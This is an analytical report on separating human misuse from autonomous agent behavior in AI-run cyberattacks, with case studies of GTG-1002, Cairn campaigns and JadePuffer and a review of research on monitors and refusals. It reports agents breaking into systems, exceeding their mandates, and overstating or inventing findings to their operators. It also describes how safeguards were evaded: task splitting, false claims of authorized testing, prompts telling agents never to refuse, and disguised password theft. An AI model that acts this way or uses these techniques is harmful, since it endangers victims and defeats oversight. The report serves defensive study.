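# Where human misuse ends and autonomous agent behavior begins in delegated operations

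## What misuse, autonomy and delegation mean

In a delegated operation, a human sets a goal and an AI agent makes some or all of the decisions that follow. Most such operations are harmless, as when someone asks for a market report or a software repair and the agent works out the steps. An operation with a criminal goal is hard to classify. It is misuse of an AI system because a human wanted the harm, but it is also autonomous behavior because the agent chose most of what happened to the victims. Much of the work on AI risk treats misuse and autonomous behavior as separate subjects.

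A user who gives the instruction "get me money from online shops" has decided what they hope to gain and hardly anything else. Somebody still has to decide whether to target a few large shops or hundreds of small ones, which ones to choose, and whether to spare some, such as those that sell medicines. Somebody also has to pick a method, which could be false refund claims, stolen card numbers or a break-in through a flaw in the checkout software. If a break-in yields customer records, somebody has to decide whether to sell them or threaten the shop with publishing them, and a threat needs a price and a deadline. Somebody also has to decide when to end the operation. A user working with a chatbot that only answers questions makes all these choices and asks for help along the way, while a user with an agent can leave all of them to the agent.

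### The terms

In this report, an agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, planning steps, acting and reacting to the results. Definitions differ on whether an agent must be independent. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, limits the term to systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) requires only that the software contain one or more AI models and take actions in some environment. The second definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much the human decides.

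The user is the person or group, criminal or not, that sets the agent's goal. Feng and colleagues also count an AI system as a user when it sends a request to another agent, as when a chatbot consults a specialized medical agent. In this report, "user" always means a human, because the broader definition, though sensible for engineers, would hide the human at the start of the chain. The developer is the company that trains the model and, in some cases, also serves it to users.

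The mandate is what the user told or allowed the agent to do, explicitly or by clear implication. Misuse is harm that a human intentionally uses an AI system to cause. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human decisions, regardless of whose goal it pursues.

This report uses "misalignment" to mean a model's pursuit of ends or means that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more broadly, for behavior that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. Under that definition, an agent that faithfully robs shops for a thief is misaligned with nearly everyone except its user. Every successful misuse would then count as misalignment, and the term could not distinguish the two.

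### Three questions in one

"Was it misuse or autonomy?" is a poor question because an incident can involve both. It also combines three things that can be found out separately: who wanted the harm, who made the decisions, and whether the agent went beyond its mandate. Misuse concerns the first and autonomy the second. People who worry about autonomous AI often have the third in mind, an agent doing something its user never asked for, but an agent can make many decisions without exceeding its mandate.

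Crossing the question of who wanted the harm with the question of the mandate gives four kinds of case. The examples are invented.

| | The agent stayed within its mandate | The agent went beyond its mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **The user wanted harm** | *Misuse within the mandate.* A thief tells an agent to copy card numbers from a shop's database, and it copies them. | *Misuse beyond the mandate.* The thief tells the agent to leave pharmacies alone. It breaks into a pharmacy anyway, because the card numbers there are easier to reach. |
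| **The user did not want harm** | *Unintended harm within the mandate.* A shop owner tells an agent to check a rival's prices every second. It does, and the rival's small server fails. | *Unintended harm beyond the mandate.* The owner asks for a list of the rival's published prices. The agent meets a login page, guesses the password and copies the customer file. |

Autonomy has no row or column because it can be high or low in any of the four. The thief's agent might ask permission before each step or run alone for a week, and the thief would want the card numbers either way. The usual terms fit the pharmacy case worst. It is misuse because the thief set out to steal, and also misalignment because the agent did something that the thief had expressly ruled out and that no developer wanted either.

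The lines in the table are less sharp than they look. Guessing the password is overreach for the shop owner's agent, because a law-abiding person who asks for a price list does not authorize a break-in, but it is well within the mandate of the thief's agent. Lawful requests carry unspoken limits that come from the law and ordinary decency, and criminal requests carry far fewer. "Get me money from online shops" arguably covers extortion. It is unclear whether it also covers threats against a shopkeeper's children, which the thief may never have thought about. A broader criminal mandate leaves more decisions to the agent, but fewer of the agent's possible actions clearly exceed it. Looking only for overreach therefore misses some of the operations in which the human decided least.

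Whether a user wanted the harm is also a matter of degree. The owner who ordered a price check every second may have had no idea that it could do damage, or may have known and not cared. Commenters on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) discussed the same problem with much larger harms. One took the post to be arguing that much of the danger, perhaps most of it, lies in negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, pointed out that calling something an accident need not excuse anybody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The bottom row of the table therefore ranges from blameless users to reckless ones.

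### Where the split came from

The division between misuse and everything else can be traced to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote because they thought malice had received too little attention. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and considered only scenarios in which a person or organization deploys or compromises an AI system with that aim. Intention separated malicious use from AI safety, which they described as an adjacent field that tries to ensure that systems reliably achieve the goals of their designers and users without unintended harm.

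That description of AI safety assumes that designers and users want roughly the same thing. When a user delegates a crime, an agent can't satisfy both halves of the definition, because reliably achieving the user's goals means failing its designers.

Brundage and colleagues also set aside dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competitors who cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Dafoe, one of the 26, took up that omission a year later in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which reported that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents meant systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step in a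 causal chain, and they proposed a third, structural perspective on how technology and incentives shape the situation in which people act.

Their main example was the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which a machine error resulted from human choices made well beforehand. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigation showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the vehicle look bad at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

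Delegated operations further complicate the objection about the last step, because the label can depend on where an investigator starts. An investigator who works backward from the harm first finds the agent, which chose the victim and the method, and will probably call the operation "autonomous behavior". Another who starts from the beginning finds a human who wanted money and did not care how it was obtained, and will probably call the same operation "misuse".

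The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the older division but loosens it by noting that its categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive". It sorts risks into misuse, where actors deliberately use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Cyberattacks fall under misuse and loss of control under malfunctions. In the report's account of cyberattacks, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, humans give strategic guidance, break the operation into subtasks and step in when the system makes mistakes. Classifying the whole attack as misuse leaves out little when a human is involved at every important point, but it leaves out more as the human hands more of those points to the agent.

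People easily confuse loss of control with autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which it distinguishes from the unwanted behavior of present systems. Such a scenario would require a system with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, or from a person who instructs the system to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. So even loss of control, the most extreme case in the report's chapter on malfunctions, can begin with a system doing what someone deliberately asked it to do.

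*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a broader definition. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, was assessing how AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel considers control lost when humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. That wording does not require the loss to be permanent, so an episode that humans eventually end could qualify. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named nearly the same three conditions (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) and said all three had come together in a real system.

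An obedient criminal agent fits neither definition well. If the thief can halt it, it is under somebody's control, so it falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even if the shops and the police can't stop it. The panel's definition mentions "humans" without specifying which ones. An agent can therefore carry out a delegated crime with a high degree of autonomy while remaining entirely under the criminal's control.

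### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a simple one that works through calculations all day without supervision. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. Their running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, which the last column below replaces with the instruction about online shops.

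| Level and role of the user | Division of work | The shop instruction at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request. | The thief picks a shop and asks for help with single steps. |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point. | The thief writes the threats and leaves the search for weak shops to the agent. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice and preferences. | The agent proposes targets and asks which ones the thief prefers. |
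| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only for obstacles, credentials or consequential actions. | The agent asks for a yes before it sends a ransom demand. |
| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read logs and switch it off. | The thief checks the balance. |

Every level of the autonomy scale applies equally to lawful and unlawful goals, which makes the scale hard to use here. This hardly matters when the user is honest, because each return to the user is a chance to catch a mistake before it hurts someone. A thief may use the same approval step to stop the agent from doing something that would get him caught, but he has no reason to stop it from robbing the shop. A lower level of autonomy puts more human judgment into the operation, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the user intends.

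The levels also don't account for which decisions the user makes. Feng and colleagues come close to this point when they conclude that an agent that can earn revenue alone and one that needs a simple approval to do so carry similar risks in practice. They also warn that disengaged users may approve actions without thinking. A thief who clicks "yes" forty times may not have shaped any of those decisions, while one who names the victim and the ransom in a single sentence has shaped a great deal of the operation.

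### The six decisions

For a delegated operation it is more informative to ask who made each of the decisions that gave the harm its form. Six of them recur:

1. The aim: what the operation is meant to achieve.
2. The victims: whom it targets, and how many.
3. The methods: how it gets what it wants from them.
4. The use made of the results, including any demand, its amount and its deadline.
5. The limits: what the operation must not do, and whom it must spare.
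6. When to stop.

Some decisions in an operation may be made by someone other than the user or the agent. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests has set some of the limits, provided the refusals hold. A decision can also go unmade and still affect the outcome. If nobody thinks about when to stop, the operation continues until the money for computing runs out or a victim shuts it down.

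The thief who writes "get me money from online shops" has made the first decision and left the other five open. Another thief makes all six by naming one shop, pointing the agent to a known flaw in its checkout page, setting the ransom at $5,000, and telling the agent to touch nothing else and to quit after a week. Both have committed misuse, and both could run the agent at level 5 and leave it unsupervised. The following sections record who made each of the six decisions in each incident, leaving an entry blank where the published account does not show who made that decision.

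## The 2025 espionage campaign that was split into harmless-looking tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that ran largely through Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Nearly everything outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a shorter summary the company published under the same title.

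Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention" in its summary, but wrote of autonomous operations "with human supervision" in the full report. Both can be true, because a supervisor may do very little of the work and still make the most important decisions.

### Who decided what in each phase

The humans chose the targets and built a program that passed work to many instances of Claude and collected the results. Once they entered a target, Claude worked mostly alone and came back to them for approval at certain points. Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign, and "campaign" here seems to mean the attack on one target.

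| Phase | What the humans decided | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Which organizations to attack, and what to tell Claude about the purpose | Almost nothing |
| 2. Surveying the target | To begin the survey | Which systems to examine, and which looked valuable |
| 3. Finding a way in | Whether to go from surveying to breaking in | Which weakness to use, and how |
| 4. Moving further in | Whether to use stolen credentials, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems | Which credentials to try, and where |
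| 5. Collecting data | Which data to take out and keep | Which data to read, and how to rank it by intelligence value |
| 6. Records and handover | Whether to pass the access on to other teams, as the group apparently did | What to write down |

Anthropic gave rough times for two of these phases. Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, while the human took two to ten minutes to read the findings and approve the break-in. Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the human's part took five to twenty minutes.

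### What the 80–90% figure counts

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In its summary, the company applied the same figure to the whole campaign, which is a broader claim because choosing targets and building the framework are not tactical work. The company said it had analyzed the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but did not otherwise explain the calculation.

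The figure is probably best read as a share of effort, since Anthropic also wrote that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", though effort has no obvious unit. The figure can hardly be a plain count of actions. Humans stepped in a few times per campaign while Claude made thousands of requests, so a count would put the agent's share well above 90 percent. Whether it could be a share of working time is unclear, because the human minutes in Anthropic's two examples come to between 1 and 14 percent of the total, depending on which ends of the ranges one combines.

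Anthropic also treated the speed of the requests as proof of autonomy. Its summary first gave a rate of thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, an analysis by the research and advisory firm Forrester, compares the problem to one that companies have had for years with malicious bots. But even a simple script can outpace any human without deciding anything, so speed is poor evidence of who made the decisions.

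The 80–90% figure measures an amount of work, whatever its unit, and an agent's share of the work can differ greatly from its share of the important decisions. Suppose a campaign against one company takes 200 steps, of which the agent carries out 170, or 85 percent, and humans carry out 30. If we divide 100 points among the decisions according to how much the outcome for the victims would have changed had each decision gone the other way, most of the 200 steps get no points because they are routine.

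| Decision | Made by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Which company to attack | Humans | 40 |
| Whether to break in | Humans | 20 |
| Whether to use the stolen credentials | Humans | 10 |
| Which data to take out | Humans | 15 |
| Which weakness to use | Agent | 5 |
| Which route to take inside the network | Agent | 5 |
| Which data to recommend as valuable | Agent | 5 |

By weight, the same campaign is 85 percent human. Other weights are defensible, and the split also depends heavily on how the humans gave their approval. If they approved every recommendation without reading it, the 45 points for the last three human decisions arguably belong to the agent, giving it 60 of the 100 points. Choosing between these descriptions of GTG-1002 would require knowing how often the operators rejected or changed Claude's proposals, and Anthropic published no figures on that.

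### Doubts about the account

Murray (2025), of the University of Melbourne, objected in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the attackers' tools or computers, that other organizations can look for in their own systems. Murray also reported a wider complaint in the security industry that AI's role in the attacks was unclear. Forrester judged that the campaign was not quite autonomous or fully agentic, since humans still gave direction at critical points. Experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought that Anthropic had probably exaggerated its claim and played down the human role.

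Indicators of compromise would help outsiders confirm that the intrusions took place, but they would need the exchanges between the operators and Claude to see who decided what. Anthropic also acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude, so its estimate excludes any planning the operators did in meetings, any work they did in other software and any results they checked by hand. The 80–90% figure therefore probably understates the human share, although nobody outside the group can say by how much.

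Claude also often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Murray wrote that it "frequently lied" to them, but he attributed this to hallucination, the tendency of AI models to produce false statements. Nothing in the published account suggests that Claude was trying to sabotage the operation, so these look like errors rather than attempts to pursue a goal of its own.

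The errors bear on who was in charge because a human at an approval point relies on what the agent reports, and a false report can change the decision. Anthropic wrote that the group had to validate all claimed results carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to reconcile with reviews that lasted a few minutes. Perhaps the operators checked results elsewhere and did more work than Anthropic could see. Or perhaps they checked too little, and some of their approvals were formalities.

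### Splitting a task so that nobody sees the whole

The group got Claude to cooperate partly through task splitting, which means dividing a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. It works because the user knows the whole plan, while each model instance is given only its own part. A burglar could hire a van from one firm, order a ladder from another and ask a neighbor when the shop next door closes, and none of them would have reason to suspect a burglary. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that an agent normally starts each session afresh, while its user remembers the earlier ones.

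The operators also lied about the purpose. According to Anthropic, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. An instance that believed this story could see the entire operation and still take it for honest work, which splitting the tasks would not achieve on its own.

This complicates the claim that the agent "chose" a crime. A break-in can consist of the same steps as a security test that the owner ordered. They differ in the owner's permission, which an agent usually can't verify. If nothing Claude had seen showed that the owners hadn't agreed, then only the humans chose to commit a crime, even though Claude chose which weaknesses and routes to use. Criminal law deals with people who commit crimes through someone unwitting under the doctrine of innocent agency.

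That excuse gets weaker in the later phases. Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which would be an odd task in a test of a client's defenses. An instance that did this sorting had a clue to the real purpose, unless it too had received the data as an isolated job. Forrester says the attackers created a gap between the context needed to carry out the attack and the context needed to recognize it as malicious. That gap may well have varied between instances.

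It is also unclear whether the attackers or Claude split the attack into tasks. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the attackers broke it down into small tasks, but wrote in the full report that the framework used Claude as an orchestrator, which divided the attack into tasks for other instances of Claude. If Claude divided the attack, at least one instance needed enough information about the plan to do so, whereas no instance would have needed any if humans had divided it.

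The orchestrator could have known the overall plan without knowing that it was malicious. Agents routinely break large jobs into smaller ones, and an orchestrator that believed it was running a defensive test would have divided the work in the same way. The other instances would then have lacked the overall plan only because they didn't need it for their tasks. It would be different if the orchestrator had known that the aim was theft and had hidden this from the other instances so that they would go along. The published account is consistent with both possibilities, though the cover story makes the innocent one more likely.

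In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an experimental system in which one model deceived others. This coordinating model received a difficult hacking exercise in full and passed pieces of it to stronger models without revealing what they were for. It solved none of the exercises alone, but 37 to 40 percent with the stronger models. The models with the necessary skill therefore did not know the aim. The researchers had designed the system to conceal it, so the coordinating model did not come up with the concealment on its own initiative.

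### How hidden intent and long tasks affect refusals

In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents refuse harmful requests that do not look harmful. They wrote 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. The harmful tasks had three levels of how well they hid their purpose and three levels of how many steps they took. Eight models from 2025 worked through the tasks with simulated tools, so no real harm could result.

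Refusals fell as the purpose became harder to see. The number of steps had no consistent effect, and some models refused the longest tasks more often than the shortest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to incompetence, since an agent that loses track of a long task may stop in a way that looks like a refusal. They had also considered that a long plan might give the agent more clues to the purpose. Refusal rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

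Another comparison in the same study may matter more for delegated operations. In one condition the agent had to pick its own tools, and in the other the researchers supplied the right tool for each step. All eight models refused more often when the researchers supplied the tools. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, for example, refused 27 percent of the time when it picked the tools and 70 percent when it did not. Ma and colleagues think that planning competes with the safety training. If so, a user who leaves the methods to the agent gets help with planning and is also less likely to be refused.

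Most models decided whether to refuse before they began and rarely stopped later. GPT-5 made about three quarters of its refusals after it had started work, and on average it carried out 14 percent of the harmful steps in a task. Qwen3-32B, which hardly ever stopped midway, carried out 79 percent. Refusing at the outset can also keep the harm low. Qwen3-235B-Instruct made almost all its refusals then and carried out 24 percent of the harmful steps. But an agent that judges a task only at the outset can't use what it learns later, and in an operation like GTG-1002 the facts that reveal the harm may come late.

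Ma and colleagues also asked the models, before they began, whether the harmful tasks might cause harm. The models put the probability above 99 percent, but many still went ahead when given the tasks, so ignorance does not explain most of these failures. Each agent in this experiment was given the whole task. An instance that receives only one fragment of a split operation may have no evidence of harm, and better refusal training would then do little good.

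### Watching requests, sessions and accounts

A developer can see more than any one instance of the agent can. It can run a monitor, a second system that reads the agent's traffic and flags what looks harmful, and decide how much the monitor reads. Several experiments have compared narrow and wide views. They used different tasks, so their percentages are not comparable.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared two monitors on harmful tasks that were split up within a single conversation. One judged each message on its own, and the other read the whole conversation up to that point. With false alarms limited to at most 10 percent of harmless conversations, the first flagged 78 percent of the harmful tasks and the second flagged 96 percent.

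The difference grows when the parts lie in separate sessions. In tests by Isak and Dressman, a monitor that judged each session alone was nearly always right when it raised an alarm but found only 44.6 percent of the misuse. Their own method ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components that a given kind of harm requires. For each session the system then notes, as a row of ones and zeros, which components the model's answers supplied, and it merges the rows by the rule

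V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ means that a component counts as present if any session supplied it. If there are four components, a session with the row (1, 0, 0, 0) and another with (0, 0, 1, 0) give (1, 0, 1, 0), so the user has two of the four. The system raises an alarm when the share passes a set threshold.

This method found 75 percent of the misuse. Isak and Dressman argue that a finished product is harder to disguise than an intention. However, the method can only find harms that experts have broken down in advance, and it assumes that the user keeps to one account.

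The earlier *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also tracked users across sessions, by keeping each user's most suspicious requests and judging them together. Its score is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model, the score rose from 0.71 on single requests to 0.86 on users, but for another it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision still dropped when a user mixed a few harmful requests with many harmless ones.

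The 2026 experiment by Brown and colleagues went further by spreading the parts over several accounts. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks contained in one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over accounts. The researchers then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8 percent of the attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55 percent at the same false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt nearly 15,000 of them. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier, but its advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and real services have far more harmless traffic than this experiment did.

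Even with the full record, it is hard to say at which step a series of harmless-looking acts turns into a crime. Pramod and colleagues defined a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that achieved the user's goal. The monitor that caught 96 percent of the split-up tasks raised its first alarm inside this window in only 17 percent of them, and the best monitor on this measure reached 50 percent. Nearly all the misplaced alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The start of the window is also uncertain. An AI model marked it, and when a second model repeated the work on 40 conversations, the two picked exactly the same message in about two thirds of them.

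### The six decisions in GTG-1002

In GTG-1002, the users intended the harm, and nothing Anthropic published shows Claude going beyond what they allowed. The case is therefore misuse within the mandate, with a high degree of autonomy in the methods. The humans kept control over the choice of victims, which distinguishes the case from some later campaigns that began with a short instruction.

| Decision | The human operators | The agent | Anthropic |
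|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Chose espionage | | |
| The victims | Chose the organizations | Chose systems and accounts inside them | |
| The methods | Supplied the tools and approved each break-in | Chose the weaknesses and the routes | |
| The use made of the results | Decided what to take out and keep; made no reported demand | Ranked the data by intelligence value | |
| The limits | Reserved certain steps for their own approval | | Trained Claude to refuse harmful work, which the operators got around |
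| When to stop | | | Banned the accounts it identified |

Anthropic did not report how the operators or the agent would have ended a campaign if nobody had interfered. Banning the accounts cut off the group's access to Claude through them, but other teams may have kept any access to victims' systems that the group had already given them.

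## Mass break-ins started by a short instruction

The operators of GTG-1002 named each organization and approved each break-in. About a year later, a Chinese-speaking hacker directed AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents got into over 100 of them. Reuters reported the case on October 19, 2026, and named some of the victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

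Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found the campaign while searching the web for Cairn control panels left open by mistake. Cairn is an open-source platform that coordinates several AI agents working on one problem. From about October 2, Fagerland found roughly two dozen copies in malicious use and could watch the agents work. In *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), he explained that a user gives Cairn a target and an objective, and the agents then examine the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in. Cairn's author wrote on X that the platform was not designed for hacking.

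### What the user specified and what the agents chose

The instructions outlined the user's preferred ways of breaking in. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the agents had to find a way to run code on a website without signing in. Fagerland believed that the user wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems to steal money later. If so, the user delegated only the break-ins, which an agent could carry out without being told about the planned theft.

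The victims were mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Reuters did not report how the user picked them. Cairn starts from a target, so the user probably supplied the addresses, perhaps from a list that another program had compiled. Nobody seems to have checked the addresses closely, because two of the sites look like poor places to steal card payments. The site the agents breached at SharkNinja, a home appliance maker, held only product support information, and the Cummins site belonged to an outside vendor.

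The user sketched the methods, and the agents decided nearly everything else about them. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server behind it. The agents chose this system themselves after the user had picked the company. That choice is still within the mandate of someone who wants access through any system that provides it.

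The extent of the damage is unclear. Reuters could not establish how much data left the victims' systems, and Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The figure of "over 100 breached" therefore covers every company where the agents got into at least one system, which may have been an unimportant one.

### What an attempt cost

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. That comes to about $4.17 for each of 1,200 attempts and $50 for each of 100 successes. The success rate, about 8.3 percent, connects the two figures:

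cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = $4.17 ÷ 0.083 ≈ $50.

The number of attempts is slightly uncertain. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives NorForge's count as 1,269 attack projects by three groups of hackers, of which the Chinese-speaking group ran 1,139. Dividing $5,000 by 1,139 gives a cost of $4.39 per attempt. The $5,000 estimate is much less certain. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* points out that NorForge had no usage data, and the estimate leaves out the campaign's other costs. The agents apparently ran on a mixture of Claude Code and DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, but TechRadar notes that the mixture is hard to determine, and models differ widely in price. Even if the true bill were ten times higher, an attempt would have cost about $42 and a success about $500.

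At a few dollars per attempt, a user can try every site that fits a description and see later which ones were worth attacking, rather than picking targets in advance as someone who needed a week for each break-in would. The human still decides who gets attacked, but only by describing a category, and may never have heard of most of the companies in it.

The scale also makes supervision difficult. A successful intrusion took around 23 hours, and at least one project ran for more than five days. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a human made four to six decisions per target. At the same rate, this campaign's 1,200 targets in about three weeks would have required 4,800 to 7,200 decisions, or one every four to six minutes, day and night. The real number would have been lower because most attempts failed before the later decisions, but one person could hardly have run this campaign without delegating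 most of it.

### Agents that looked for their own targets

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described a user in Zhuhai, China, who left even the search for targets to an agent. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model and took commands through the messaging app Telegram. The researchers recovered the log of one session, from May 7, but found no input from the user after the initial task.

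The agent began with one software product. It found 84 installations on the internet and identified one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because of the owner's configuration. The agent then decided the product had too few installations and dropped it. It compared ten families of products by how many organizations used them, looked through published attack code, and chose a business tool with about 647,000 installations, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems, contacted roughly 40, and found three with outdated versions. Its attacks on those three failed, as did a scan of more than 50 others, after which the log ends.

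There is no evidence in this log that the agent selected victims based on who they were. It chose a piece of software, and organizations running a vulnerable version became targets. Unit 42 did not establish whether the user or the agent had limited the search to China.

Unit 42 concluded that such attacks can work and that this one nearly did, since only the targets' settings prevented a break-in. That seems too generous to the attack, because secure settings are a normal reason for attacks to fail. The log is better evidence that an agent can abandon a failed plan and choose new victims without being told to.

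Symantec, another security company, captured even broader instructions given to an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the agent tried to use Symantec's honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including finding targets, breaking in, stealing passwords, installing software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense, and reinfecting systems after their owners had cleaned them. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the user intended but not what the agent could achieve.

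This agent was designed to do its reasoning on other people's AI models, through exposed services or stolen access keys. The owners pay for the computing, and a developer that traces the traffic finds them instead of the criminal. Banning accounts, as Anthropic did to GTG-1002, would then mostly affect victims.

The captured instructions were long. They described about 74 tools and disguised password theft as ordinary software development to get past the models' refusals. The user had decided much of the purpose and method in advance but had not specified the victims.

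Short instructions can rest on similar preparation. Cairn's standard prompts already include an instruction never to refuse a task, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), which covered another campaign. Someone who types 100 characters into Cairn therefore relies on decisions its author made earlier. The length of an instruction is a poor measure of how much humans decided, as was the agent's share of the work in GTG-1002.

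### Where humans did the work that succeeded

The user in Zhuhai also attacked systems by hand, and all the successes that Unit 42 confirmed came from that work, including taking data from three organizations and running commands on 11 systems. The user spent several days on a government body in Malaysia, refining the attack and hiding where it came from, while the agent worked through Chinese systems indiscriminately. The user seems to have handled the most important target personally and delegated the rest to the agent.

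The agent also harmed its user. When the user asked it over Telegram to start a file server, it shared the user's entire home directory, including access keys, target lists and the agent's own logs. Unit 42 learned of the operation through this exposure. Starting the server was within the agent's mandate, but sharing that directory was a mistake the user is unlikely to have wanted. There is no reason to think the agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

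Agents did better without help in later campaigns. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organizations, including semiconductor companies and human rights groups. They gained access to or took data from 10 of them, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. The attackers falsely told the models that every job was an authorized security test, and neither of the two model families refused. Still, one task came with addresses, group names and shared passwords for the target's network, which the attackers must have obtained beforehand.

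Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an attack that Amazon's security researchers observed. A user gave agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal of gaining control of a machine. At one university, the agents failed for nearly a day before they found a previously unknown flaw. The user then intervened for one session, gave them a route into a second university's network and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the user had opened that route by using the agents' discovery, which would mean that the human choice to bring in the second network depended on a flaw only the agents had found.

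The Zhuhai agent failed in May, and the others succeeded from August on. The models may well have improved, but the campaigns also differed in their targets, tools and preparation, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much better the agents became.

### JadePuffer and the claim that no human was involved

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig made the strongest claim of agent independence, about an operation it named JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as the first ransomware attack that an agent had run from start to finish, with "no human at the keyboard". Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The agent broke into a server, collected passwords and access keys, moved on to a database, encrypted 1,342 configuration entries and left a ransom note. When a login failed,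 it found and fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

On the day Constantin's article appeared, Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, described a much larger human role in an interview with the news site CyberScoop. According to Clark, as relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, a human had set up and directed the operation, chosen the victim, and provided the server that controlled the attack and another that received the stolen data. Someone had also obtained the credentials for the victim's database in an earlier break-in and supplied them to the operation, so the agent did not collect them itself.

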